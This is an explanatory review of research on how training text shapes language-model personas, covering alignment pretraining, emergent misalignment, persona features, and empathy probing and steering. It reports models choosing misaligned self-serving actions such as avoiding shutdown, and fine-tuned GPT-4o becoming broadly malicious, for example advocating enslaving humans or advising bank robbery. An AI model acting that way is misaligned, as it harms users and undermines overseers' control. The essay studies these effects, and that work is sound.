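Text can also affect a model's behaviour by describing the sort of character the model later plays. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and asked each one, as an AI assistant, to choose between two actions. One action would serve the AI's own ends, for example by helping it avoid shutdown.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned action |
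|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving badly | 51% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving well | 9% |

The added texts covered scenarios like those in some of the questions. On questions without matching texts, the stories about well-behaved AIs reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, but the stories about badly behaved AIs had no effect. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful and harmless assistant, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan.

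Multiple-choice answers from small models are weak evidence about what a capable AI would do. But many of the helpful texts described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it, so text that includes a temptation to do harm can still make a model less likely to choose it. Accounts of people who nearly hurt someone and then stopped might have a similar effect, though Tice and colleagues studied only text about AI.

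### From bad advice to general malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow harmful task to broadly harmful behavior *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the spread didn't happen when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. So the model was probably learning from what the code implied about its writer, as the persona selection model predicts.

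In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad answers. After they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. They also rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers without showing it examples, and it too became broadly malicious. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

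To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations for pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 that became most active after training on bad answers, then used steering to narrow these to ten that strongly controlled the malice. One of them, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the malice.

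Because the features come from pretraining text, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something the model already had. Just 200 good examples were enough to remove the malicious behaviour caused by training on insecure code. But the method tracks only features already in the autoencoder's dictionary, so it has the bias towards reused patterns that Marks and colleagues warned about.

### Where the villains come from

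Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of text that persona features respond to. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17 to 35% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Features for manipulation and sarcasm became more active, and features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature for a harmful persona made 62% of answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning did. Steering with randomly chosen features in the other three models had almost no effect.

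Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated the features that could cause misalignment. The top pages included:

- descriptions of villains on fan sites
- texts about coercive control and submission
- first-person accounts of abuse
- vigilantes' reports that present violence as self-defence
- sarcastic opinion pieces.

If models learn malice from such pages, training on more of them might bring it out. Vetter and colleagues trained models on lightly cleaned versions of the pages. The most misaligned model gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, and about a third of its answers were incoherent. When they instead trained models on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same pages, up to 10.4% of answers were misaligned and most remained coherent. In the same model, questions and answers inspired by random pages led to only 4.0%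 misaligned answers, so the subject matter contributed too. Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from human-written data, but only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a villain the model already represents to the role of the assistant, more than create a new one. That fits how little fine-tuning is needed. However, they used a public corpus as a stand-in for the models' training data, which is secret, and a page that activates a feature in the trained model isn't necessarily one the model learned that feature from.

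### Does a model learn the perpetrator's viewpoint?

These results suggest that models learn in pretraining to write as people who want to hurt or control others, and that bad training can later bring out this way of writing in the assistant. It's less clear that the features represent the perpetrator's viewpoint. Fan sites usually describe villains from the outside, and many first-person accounts of abuse presumably come from people who suffered it. A feature that responds to all of these might represent domination regardless of who describes it. Researchers could check by describing the same incident from the perpetrator's and the victim's viewpoints and comparing how active the feature is. If it were equally active on both, a filter that removed the pages where it was most active would remove victims' accounts too.

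*Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) also suggests that viewpoint matters. Several models answered moral questions less accurately after reading stories about harm, and the drop was larger for first-person stories than for third-person versions of the same events. On questions about vulnerable groups, stories about the neglect or mistreatment of those groups had a larger effect than stories about murder. But stories in the training data may affect a model differently from stories it has just read.

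### What if victims wrote more of it?

No study seems to have measured whether the mix of victims' and perpetrators' accounts in the training data changes what a model learns, but there is reason to expect some effect. "I've never told anyone what happened that night" could begin either kind of account. If perpetrators wrote 10% of the training texts that begin this way, a good predictor should start with a 10% estimate that the writer is a perpetrator. Suppose perpetrators are three times as likely as victims to write the next phrase. The estimate then rises to 25%. If perpetrators had written 90% of those texts, the same phrase would raise the estimate from 90% to 96%. After a phrase that perpetrators are a hundred times as likely to write, the two estimates would be 92% and 99.9%. The mix should therefore matter most when the text doesn't make the writer's role clear.

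To find out whether it affects more than this guess, researchers could write up a large set of violent incidents three times, as the victim, the perpetrator and a court would describe them. They would train small models that differ only in which versions they are trained on. Four mixes could range from all victims' accounts to all perpetrators' accounts, and a fifth could contain only court reports. The rest of the corpus would have to exclude similar accounts, which would otherwise outweigh the differences between the mixes. A language model could write the matched versions, but the researchers should repeat the experiment with real testimony and confessions, since Vetter and colleagues got different results from human and synthetic text.

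Training three copies of the model on each of the five mixes would take a modest amount of compute, at most 2,880 processor-hours, because each of Li and colleagues' models took less than 12 hours on 16 processors. One of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 processor-hours.

The models would then take three tests:

1. *Ambiguous openings.* Researchers would check whether each model continues as the victim or as the perpetrator.
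2. *Who gets hurt.* Using new incidents such as Maria's fall, they would test whether each model represents the injured person and predicts what she will need.
3. *Bad advice.* After giving all the models the same post-training, they would fine-tune them on harmful medical advice and measure how far the malice spreads. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models with under a billion weights, so small models should be enough.

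If the amount of harmful text is all that matters, models trained on the five mixes should differ on the first test and perform similarly on the other two. If viewpoint has a deeper effect, the models trained mostly on text written by perpetrators might become malicious more easily, though the 4chan results suggest that they might also be easier to correct. They might even do as well as the others on the second test, as a skilled torturer would.

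## Is there an empathy direction inside a model, and does it control anything?

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has broken her leg and is still waiting for painkillers, and it replies, "That sounds really painful, and the waiting must make it worse." *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examines what produces replies like this. The model might represent what the user feels and use that representation when it answers, or it might only reproduce the usual wording of sympathetic text.

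*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that language models did well on standardised tests of cognitive empathy but scored below people on affective empathy. Van Duijn and colleagues report that, in another study, GPT-4's answers showed the same division between the two as people's answers, while a Llama-3 model's did not. These tests don't settle whether models represent people's feelings, because a model could produce the same answers without doing so. Researchers have therefore used probes to look for empathy directions in models' activations, and have steered models along those directions. They found such directions easily, but steering had weaker and less predictable effects than the probes' success would suggest.

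### Scoring the empathy in a reply

Most of this work relies on EPITOME, a scoring scheme from Sharma, Miner and colleagues' *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). They designed it for online forums where untrained people answer strangers in distress. It gives a reply 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things. The examples here are all replies to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

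| What the reply does | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: expresses warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: communicates an understanding of the person's experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: asks about what the person hasn't said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

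Emotional reactions correspond to affective empathy, and the other two to cognitive empathy. Eight trained crowdworkers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a support network. Sharma and colleagues then trained a classifier on this data, and its labels matched the crowdworkers' about 80% of the time or more. Other researchers now use similar classifiers to score language models.

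Sharma and colleagues say they measure *expressed* empathy. "I feel really sad for you" gets two points even if the writer is only being polite or is a computer program. A reply that contains only advice or facts gets none. If a nurse answered Maria with "Painkillers are on the way" and ran to fetch them, her reply would score zero, although her running is better evidence of concern than any phrase in the table. The classifiers may also depend on stock phrases, since *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding that models trained to score empathy tend to ignore the post being answered.

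### Helping when it costs something

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) uses a definition of empathy closer to concern. A response counts as empathic if it gives up a requested task to meet someone's need, even when the task then fails. In one scenario, a player who is supposed to collect coins sees somebody being harassed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about five such scenarios. The prompt for one text in each pair described an assistant that values human wellbeing, and the prompt for the other described one that puts efficiency first.

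Cadile studied Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to drop its safety guardrails. He used 50 pairs of texts, each with one empathic text and one efficient one. For each model, he took the average activation for the empathic texts in 35 pairs, subtracted the average for the efficient texts, and tested the resulting direction on the other 15 pairs. At the best of five layers, the direction ranked an empathic text above an efficient one 99.6 to 100% of the time. Phi-3's direction still made no mistakes after Cadile removed 41 words such as "compassion" from the texts.

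The test was easy, though. Random directions ranked the texts correctly 50% of the time on average, but one in twenty scored above about 86%. The prompts had asked for two different personalities, so the two kinds of text probably differed in many ways, and a probe could succeed by detecting talk of objectives and efficiency rather than empathy.

Cadile suggests that Phi-3's probe measures the "absence of task focus" more than the presence of empathy, because every text scored below zero and the empathic ones were only less negative. This is weak evidence, since zero has no special meaning on such a scale. In the injury example, all eight sentences scored above zero, including the four about uninjured people. A better reason is that he built the direction by subtracting task-focused texts from empathic ones. The result mixes empathy with a lack of interest in the task, and nothing in the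 data separates the two.

The probes' scores for 12 new texts also cast doubt on them. Phi-3's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71, but Qwen's and Dolphin's correlated at only −0.06 and 0.18. Cadile attributes this to each model representing empathy along a different direction. That would matter if he had applied one model's direction to another model's activations, but the three models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so each probe was presumably applied to its own model. If all three probes had detected empathy, they should have given high scores to the same texts. Either they detected different things, or 12 texts were too few to tell.

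On average, steering succeeded 65.3% of the time in Qwen and 61.7% in Phi-3. Dolphin's success rate was 94.4% when Cadile steered it towards empathy, but steering it away from empathy produced empty replies or the word "move" over and over. In a scenario about a suicidal person, the rate for Qwen and Phi-3 was only 50%. Cadile sees this as resistance in a situation where safety matters. But all three models' responses to that scenario were already quite empathetic, so steering had less room to add empathy.

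When Cadile steered Qwen away from empathy in the coin scenario, it mentioned the harassment but wrote that its priority was still the mission. When he steered it toward empathy, it wrote that it couldn't ignore someone in distress. Both responses mentioned the victim, so steering seems to have changed what Qwen prioritized rather than whether it registered her. But no game was being played, so Qwen lost nothing by writing that it would give up the coins.

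### Easy to read, hard to control

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, looked for an affective and a cognitive empathy direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The affective direction was replies that scored two points for emotional reactions minus replies that scored none, and the cognitive direction used the same contrast for interpretations. Each direction used 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring examples.

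Both directions separated the examples in all three models. To check that the probes weren't just detecting surface wording, Jisun used a separate program to predict each example's group from a numerical summary of its text, and removed whatever that prediction could explain. The two groups still differed by 0.67 to 1.10 standard deviations on new examples.

Jisun then added each direction while the models answered 50 prompts, 40 of them from people seeking emotional support. An EPITOME classifier scored the replies from 0 to 2. Jisun compared the gains in score with the natural gap, which is the difference between a model's average score on emotional prompts and on neutral ones such as factual questions. These are the results for the affective direction and emotional reactions.

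| Model | Natural gap | Gain from steering | Gain as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | 0.29 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.29 | 0.05 | 4% |

The gain in Qwen is real on this measure, because twelve random directions of the same length raised the score by only 0.016 on average and the cognitive direction didn't raise it at all. In Llama, the gain appeared only at a layer where the direction was more closely tied to surface wording. In Gemma, steering up to three times as hard changed the replies substantially but never raised the score by more than 0.05, so weak steering doesn't explain its small gain. Even in Qwen, the direction might add emotional vocabulary without making a reply more empathic, and the classifier can't distinguish between the two.

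The cognitive direction produced no increase in any model, but the measure was so coarse that it could have missed a real improvement in the steered replies. In a test on 617 labelled replies, the classifier for interpretations never gave a score of 1. It was trained on few examples of that score, since only 115 of EPITOME's 3,081 Reddit replies have that label. Jisun also wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, only one reply described the person's particular experience, and the classifier didn't reliably score that one higher.

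Jisun recruited six volunteers to judge whether steering changed the replies, and first tested them on replies written to differ clearly. Leaving out ties, they picked the warmer reply 23 times out of 42 and the more understanding one 21 times out of 47, which is close to guessing. They also showed no consistent preference between steered and unsteered replies, but because they couldn't tell the test replies apart, this doesn't show that steering made no difference.

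Removing the cognitive direction from Gemma lowered its classifier score for interpretations from 0.31 to 0.11 and shortened its replies from about 100 words to 66. This was the only notable effect of removing a direction. GPT-4o, which Jisun also used as a judge, gave lower scores too, but mostly because the replies were shorter. The classifier score still fell after Jisun allowed for length, so Gemma may need this direction to express understanding, even though adding more of it had no measurable benefit. The same test on Llama and Qwen used only 15 prompts, so it could have detected only very large effects.

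### One steering step

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, calculated a separate direction for each of EPITOME's three scores in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They subtracted the average activation for 100 replies with no points from the average for 100 replies with at least one. At every token the model writes, steering replaces the activation h with

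h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength.

In the injury example, v was (6, 3), so steering with α = 1 moved the activation from (5, 3) to (11, 6). With α = 0.5 it would have moved to (8, 4.5), and with α = −1 it would have moved in the opposite direction, to (−1, 0).

In Llama, adding the real explorations direction at layer 15 with α = 1 raised the average explorations score over 200 replies from 0.15 to 0.72. Ha and colleagues say that the classifier assigning these scores gives almost only zeros and twos, so it would have counted about 15 of the 200 replies as strong explorations before steering and about 72 after. They warn against reading this as deeper interest in the person, since the steered model may just have asked more questions.

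The same step lowered Llama's score for emotional reactions by 0.225. Steering along one direction often affected the other scores, as it did for Qwen and Mistral at α = 1.

| Model and direction added | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: emotional reactions | +0.100 | 0.000 | +0.115 |
| Qwen: interpretations | −0.105 | +0.160 | +0.090 |
| Qwen: explorations | −0.015 | −0.020 | +0.120 |
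| Mistral: emotional reactions | +0.120 | −0.080 | −0.010 |
| Mistral: interpretations | +0.025 | +0.350 | −0.010 |
| Mistral: explorations | −0.040 | −0.110 | +0.050 |

Each direction raised its own score, but Qwen's emotional reactions direction raised the explorations score slightly more, and Mistral's explorations direction lowered the interpretations score twice as much as it raised the explorations score. The angles between the directions partly explain these effects on other scores. In all three models, the interpretations direction pointed partly away from the other two, with cosine similarities of −0.25 to −0.32 to emotional reactions and −0.45 to −0.53 to explorations. The emotional reactions and explorations directions were nearly at right angles to each other.

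Much of this opposition may come from how people write forum replies rather than how the model organises empathy. Someone writing a short reply may ask a question instead of offering an interpretation, so replies chosen for their questions will contain fewer interpretations. When Ha and colleagues matched the groups of replies on the other two scores in Llama, the similarity between explorations and interpretations went from −0.41 to −0.14, and steering still raised the intended scores.

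### Do the two studies disagree?

Ha and colleagues say empathy can be steered, while Jisun says that detecting an empathy direction does not give reliable control over empathy. Both studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with classifiers trained on EPITOME's labels.

The two studies report similar results for emotional reactions. At α = 1, Ha and colleagues raised the score by 0.08 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen. These gains would be about 6% and 9% of the natural gaps that Jisun measured, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed. When Ha and colleagues tried the same directions on situations from another dataset, the score rose by 0.295 in Qwen and 0.02 in Llama. Jisun also found a much larger effect in Qwen. The studies differ mainly in what they count as control, with Ha and colleagues emphasising that scores consistently moved the intended way and Jisun emphasising how little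 they moved.

The two studies differ more on the interpretations score. Ha and colleagues raised it by 0.32 in Llama and 0.16 in Qwen, while Jisun couldn't raise it at all. Steering strength doesn't seem to explain the difference. At α = 1, Ha and colleagues moved activations by the distance between the average high-scoring and low-scoring replies, and Jisun's strongest steering moved them several times as far. The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain it either, at least in Llama, where one study steered at layer 15 and the other at layer 16.

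The test material might explain it. Ha and colleagues had the model continue posts from EPITOME's own data as plain text, while Jisun took emotional prompts from a different collection. A model that continues a forum post may write more like a forum user, and EPITOME gives two points to replies that describe a similar experience of the replier's own. In one example from Ha and colleagues, the post recommends lying on the grass for a while. With steering towards interpretations, Mistral's score went from 0 to 2 for a reply agreeing that nature is calming, which hardly shows a deeper understanding of the post's writer.

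The choice of judge matters even more. Ha and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score the replies using EPITOME's instructions. It gave Llama's and Qwen's unsteered replies 1.88 and 1.78 for interpretations, which is almost full marks, while the classifier had given them 0.46 and 0.16. Steering raised GPT-5-mini's interpretation scores by only 0.03 for Llama and lowered them by 0.06 for Qwen. These results resemble Jisun's, though scores so near the maximum had little room to rise. So neither study shows that steering makes a model express a better understanding of the user. A direct comparison would test both sets of directions on the same posts and use trained readers who can pass Jisun's test with the clearly different replies.

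### Telling the model who it is

A short instruction can change a model's expressed empathy more than steering along these directions does. Ha and colleagues began prompts with sentences such as "You are a cynical person" and compared the replies with those after "You are a person". The cynical persona lowered the emotional reactions score by 0.55 in Llama, 0.74 in Qwen and 0.39 in Mistral. Steering away from emotional reactions with α = −1 lowered it by 0.22 to 0.29.

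They then checked whether personas work through the same directions. For each of ten personas, they measured how the persona shifted the average activation at layer 15, and how much of that shift lay along the three empathy directions. The part along those directions made up 2.6 to 3.1% of the shift's squared length, which means it was about 17% as long as the whole shift. Three random directions would capture less than 0.1% of the squared length, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce, but still small.

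The 3% figure may understate the directions' share of the change in empathy. A cynical persona also changes the model's vocabulary, humour and opinions, so most of the shift may have nothing to do with empathy. It is more informative to compare the effect of personas with the effect of adding a direction. In Llama and Mistral, adding the emotional reactions direction changed the score and also moved the replies' activations along that direction. Personas often changed the score while barely moving the activations along it. Models can therefore make a reply warmer or colder in ways that these directions mostly don't capture.

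Some personas also changed scores in undesirable ways. The persona "You are a black person" lowered Llama's emotional reactions score by 0.105 and raised its interpretations score by 0.48, though the rise did not appear in Qwen or Mistral. Adding the emotional reactions direction widened the gap in emotional reactions from 0.11 to 0.18, because the score rose from 1.14 to 1.26 for "a person" but only from 1.03 to 1.08 for "a black person".

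### Empathy gaps between social groups

People tend to feel less empathy for members of other groups. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) tested whether models reproduce this. They assigned a model an identity, such as a white person, and gave it a first-person account of a real event by someone from the same group or a different one. The model rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly the narrator had felt a given emotion. They used 6,050 events and varied race or ethnicity, nationality and religion.

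Most models gave higher ratings when the two identities matched. Hou and colleagues measured this gap in standard deviations of the average ratings for different pairs of identities. The gap averaged 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. For religion, Llama-3.1-70B sometimes gave higher ratings when the identities differed. For race and ethnicity, the gap in Llama-3.1-8B was about 27 points on the 100-point scale. Among nationalities, Llama-3.1-8B gave its lowest ratings when it played a person from Palestine and rated a person from Israel.

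Hou and colleagues use these ratings as a stand-in for empathy and don't claim that models empathise with anybody. The model may be predicting how a biased person would answer. This explanation has some support, because stricter instructions to stay in character increased Llama-3.1-8B's gap between nationalities from 2.40 to as much as 3.78. Even if it is correct, the gap would be a problem in a product that writes or summarises messages on behalf of someone whose identity it knows.

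A model's empathy can also depend on how the user is described. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) used 315 combinations of age, gender and culture to describe users to four models. Each model had to guess the emotion in a user's account of an experience and write a reply, which the researchers scored with EPITOME. When the models were given only one attribute, they scored lower on both tasks for users from Confucian cultures than for any other group. Adding more attributes often shrank such differences and sometimes reversed them.

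The guesses about emotion don't measure empathy very directly. Malik and colleagues measured how intense the guessed emotion was, so a low score could mean that the model assumed people from Confucian cultures feel or express less. That would be a stereotype about the user rather than indifference to her, but she might get a colder reply either way. The models also guessed badly for everyone, with an accuracy of 12 to 18%.

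### What a warm reply shows about the model

The warmth of a reply is poor evidence about what the model represents. "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" suits almost any bad news, so a model could write it after recognising little more than an unhappy tone. A specific reply is better evidence. A model that tells Maria the waiting must make the pain worse has to connect her injury with the missing painkillers, even though she never described how she felt. EPITOME gives "This must be terrifying" full marks for interpretation, even though that reply could follow many different posts.

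Warmth is even weaker evidence of concern. When Ha and colleagues told Llama to "respond empathetically", its emotional reactions score rose by 0.30, almost four times the increase from steering at α = 1. One sentence in a prompt can therefore produce much of what these scores measure. The assistant's usual warmth may come from post-training that taught it to write as if it always had such an instruction.

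A cold reply is equally hard to interpret. A model playing a cynic may represent the user's pain as fully as a model playing a nurse, and still reply unkindly because that is how the cynic talks. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same message under both personas, one that suggests pain or fear without naming it, and measuring the emotion directions for the other speaker just before the model replies. If those directions were equally active in both cases, the persona would have changed only the model's response. If they were much weaker for the cynic, the persona would also have changed how much of the user's distress the model represents.

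## Can concern for others arise from training?

A one-sentence prompt can make a model's replies warmer, but making the model concerned for others would take more, and developers could try to do it through training. Some researchers think concern could also appear without anyone aiming for it, as a side effect of using the same internal codes for oneself and for others. They proposed this to explain empathy in animals. Whether it applies to language models depends on what, if anything, they have in place of pain and pleasure.

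### The argument from shared codes

A common explanation of empathy is that evolution built it because animals that help others tend to get help in return. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues instead that its basic form comes free with the way mammals learn. The argument has five steps:

1. An animal's brain learns a *world model*, a rich internal description of its surroundings, by predicting what it will sense next.
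2. Its rewards are much simpler. Signals such as pain or the taste of food amount to a few numbers at most.
3. The animal can't experience every situation, so its brain learns a *reward model*, which estimates from the world model's description how good or bad a situation will be.
4. A good world model compresses. It uses one concept of pain for whoever is hurt, because separate concepts for "my pain" and "her pain" would need at least twice the memory and twice the experience.
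5. The codes for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" are therefore similar. A reward model that gives similar values to similar codes will treat her pain as bad too, even though it has only ever learned from the animal's own.

On this account, concern begins as a mistake. The rewards are entirely selfish, and the reward model generalises them too widely.

Millidge distinguishes concern for others from understanding their minds. Knowing what others think helps to predict what they will do, so any sufficiently powerful predictor should learn to model their thoughts, whether or not it cares about them. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly towards a fixed goal. It could simulate a person's mind in detail and be indifferent to hurting them. The belief tracking in Llama fits this argument, because a model doesn't need to care about Carla to work out what she thinks is in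 the cup.

The theory implies that all mammals should have some empathy, and more for those who resemble them. Rats become more sensitive to pain when they see another rat receive electric shocks, and they will pass up food if pulling the lever for it shocks another rat. But an evolved instinct to help one's own group would produce much the same behaviour. Millidge agrees that evolution has adjusted empathy, often downwards. In a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, the brains of both groups first responded to the pain of either side, then suppressed the response to the other side's pain.

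### Tofu and feta

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes (2024) accepts that the codes overlap but denies that the overlap produces concern. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking tofu doesn't make someone like feta. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are also alike in some ways, but only eating it fills your stomach. A world model has to distinguish the two situations to predict what happens next, and a reward model can use the same difference to value them separately.

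A small invented example shows both sides of the argument. Suppose a code has three numbers, for pain, self and other. The reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. All the weights start at zero, and after each experience, learning adjusts the weights of the active numbers.

| Situation | Code (pain, self, other) | Actual reward | Estimate after learning from own pain | Estimate after learning from both |
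|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am in pain | (1, 1, 0) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| She is in pain | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Learning from its own pain gives the animal weights of −5, −5 and 0. The estimate for her pain is then −5, which is Millidge's spillover. But this estimate is wrong whenever she is in pain and nothing happens to the animal. After enough of these experiences, the weights settle at about −3.3, −6.7 and 3.3, and the estimate for her pain becomes zero.

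The two situations still share the code for pain, and that code still has a negative weight, but the weight for "other" cancels it. Byrnes similarly says that the overlap in motive disappears while the overlap in meaning remains. For example, a baby who likes hugs might briefly feel good when somebody else gets one, until learning corrects the mistake. Byrnes also thinks that people imagine themselves in others' situations by default, but can do so with any motive, including a torturer's.

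### Does learning always correct the mistake?

Byrnes had raised this problem with Millidge in 2023. If seeing someone eat chocolate makes the brain predict a reward, and no chocolate follows, the error should eventually train the prediction away. Adults still feel for other people, so something must prevent this. Millidge replied that people do lose some empathy with age and repeated exposure. He suggested that where they keep it, another part of the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or punishment. This is a large concession, because an evolved mechanism would then explain much of what the shared codes were supposed to explain. Byrnes is willing to discuss such a mechanism but wants to know exactly how it works.

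Some spillover does seem to survive. Many adults still flinch when they see somebody punched in the stomach. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain should learn only slowly from false alarms, because tensing up fifty times for nothing is worth it to avoid one serious injury. He doesn't think this can explain why people make drastic changes to their lives for others. But it does mean that how quickly the brain corrects a mistake depends on how much harm the mistake does.

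The AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggested a different route to concern, in which people predict each other by running a simulation on their own brains and the simulated feelings come with it. Another commenter answered that when he makes a sudden comeback in a strategy game, he vividly simulates his opponent's dismay but reacts with delight.

A third proposal is that other people's welfare predicts one's own. Small children are better off when their parents are well and happy, so a child's reward model would accurately assign value to their parents' welfare. Byrnes doubts that the value would last once the child no longer needed them. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he didn't grow up thinking that driving was bad, and he started as soon as he could. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thinks people learn that they seldom gain from hurting others, and come to treat not hurting others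 as a moral principle, which restrains them even when they would gain. Byrnes replies that using a bookmark is usually useful too, but nobody thinks it's immoral to lose their place. He thinks people turn a useful habit into a moral rule only because they have an innate drive to follow the norms of those they admire.

Experiments provide evidence that people can learn to value someone's happiness because it earns them money. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* describes four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, in which another person's mental states predicted how much money the participant would get. For some participants, the other person's happiness meant a gain, and for others the relationship was reversed. Those who gained when the other person was happy later reported more empathy for that person in new situations, and the learned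 values also affected choices about helping.

This supports the third proposal better than Millidge's. The participants' rewards did depend on the other person's state, so the participants weren't making a mistake that further learning would correct. They were also adults, who already had whatever social instincts people have. To answer Byrnes, researchers would need to stop the payments and measure how long the extra empathy lasted.

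### A reward for sympathy

Byrnes proposes that evolution put concern into the rewards themselves. In 2025 he described a *sympathy reward*, produced by a proposed circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It makes people feel good when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and bad when that person seems to suffer. In the example above, this would change the actual reward for "she is in pain" from 0 to, say, −4. Learning would then preserve the concern instead of removing it.

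Genes can't specify in advance what a friend's suffering looks like, especially when the friend is far away. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how the brain might solve this problem. Evolution could build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for a spider that someone believes is behind the sofa. If only visible spiders triggered a punishment, people would learn to feel better by shutting their eyes. So he proposes that the brain also learns a predictor, which feeds into the reward circuit and can trigger a real punishment at the thought of a spider nearby. The thought of an absent friend in trouble could trigger a punishment in the same way.

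Similar codes therefore matter in Byrnes's account too, but the generalisation happens before the brain issues the reward, so later learning treats the result as a real reward rather than an error. His position is closer to Millidge's reply about friends and enemies than the title of his own 2024 essay suggests.

A sympathy reward wouldn't always make people kind. Someone who feels bad about another person's suffering can escape the feeling by looking away or by coming to see that person as unimportant. Byrnes thinks the suffering becomes pleasant to them if they see the sufferer as an enemy. He also thinks people are willing to help partly because of a separate reward for others' approval.

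One commenter objected, citing a survey from Afghanistan in which 63% of respondents said they would help a wounded enemy combatant who had killed somebody close to them. Byrnes answered that people can switch within seconds between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend. That may be true, but it would let the theory fit almost any reaction. Byrnes himself doubts that psychological experiments could settle the matter, because he could easily explain either result.

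### Is niceness natural?

Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, argues against a broader hope that an AI trained among other agents will become kind because kindness helps it get along with them. He says an agent could get the benefits that kindness gave our ancestors in many ways without being kind. For example, it could keep its promises because it expects its partners to retaliate if it breaks them. He also thinks the kindness humans developed depended on details of their ancestral environment that an AI's training won't reproduce.

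A comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* gives a more specific reason, based on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's work. Genes spread locally, so our ancestors mostly dealt with others who behaved as they did, and with the same individuals repeatedly. Cooperating is advantageous under those conditions. A powerful AI would have little reason to think that its choices and ours are correlated in this way.

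Soares's critics mostly accept that kindness isn't guaranteed. One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* agreed that it won't arise by default, but disagreed that only a freak combination of conditions could produce it. Another preferred the word "contingent" to "unnatural", because friendly behaviour has evolved often and reliably. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI could plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, much as people are to animals. Another suggestion was that if researchers understood people's innate social drives, they could design suitable ones for an AI without copying the human ones.

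The dispute is therefore largely about how wide a range of training conditions leads to kindness. Evolution shows that at least some conditions do, but not how close ordinary AI training comes to them.

### Mirror neurons in a small network

Mirror neurons, which researchers found in macaques in the early 1990s, respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey perform the same action. Many accounts of human empathy rely on a similar system in people. Millidge thinks we should expect such neurons in any good world model, since a neuron that responds to grasping, whoever does it, is no more surprising than one that responds to a cup wherever it appears. He predicted that networks trained among other agents would develop them. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) aims for this property directly by aligning a system's representations of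 actions it observes with those of actions it carries out.

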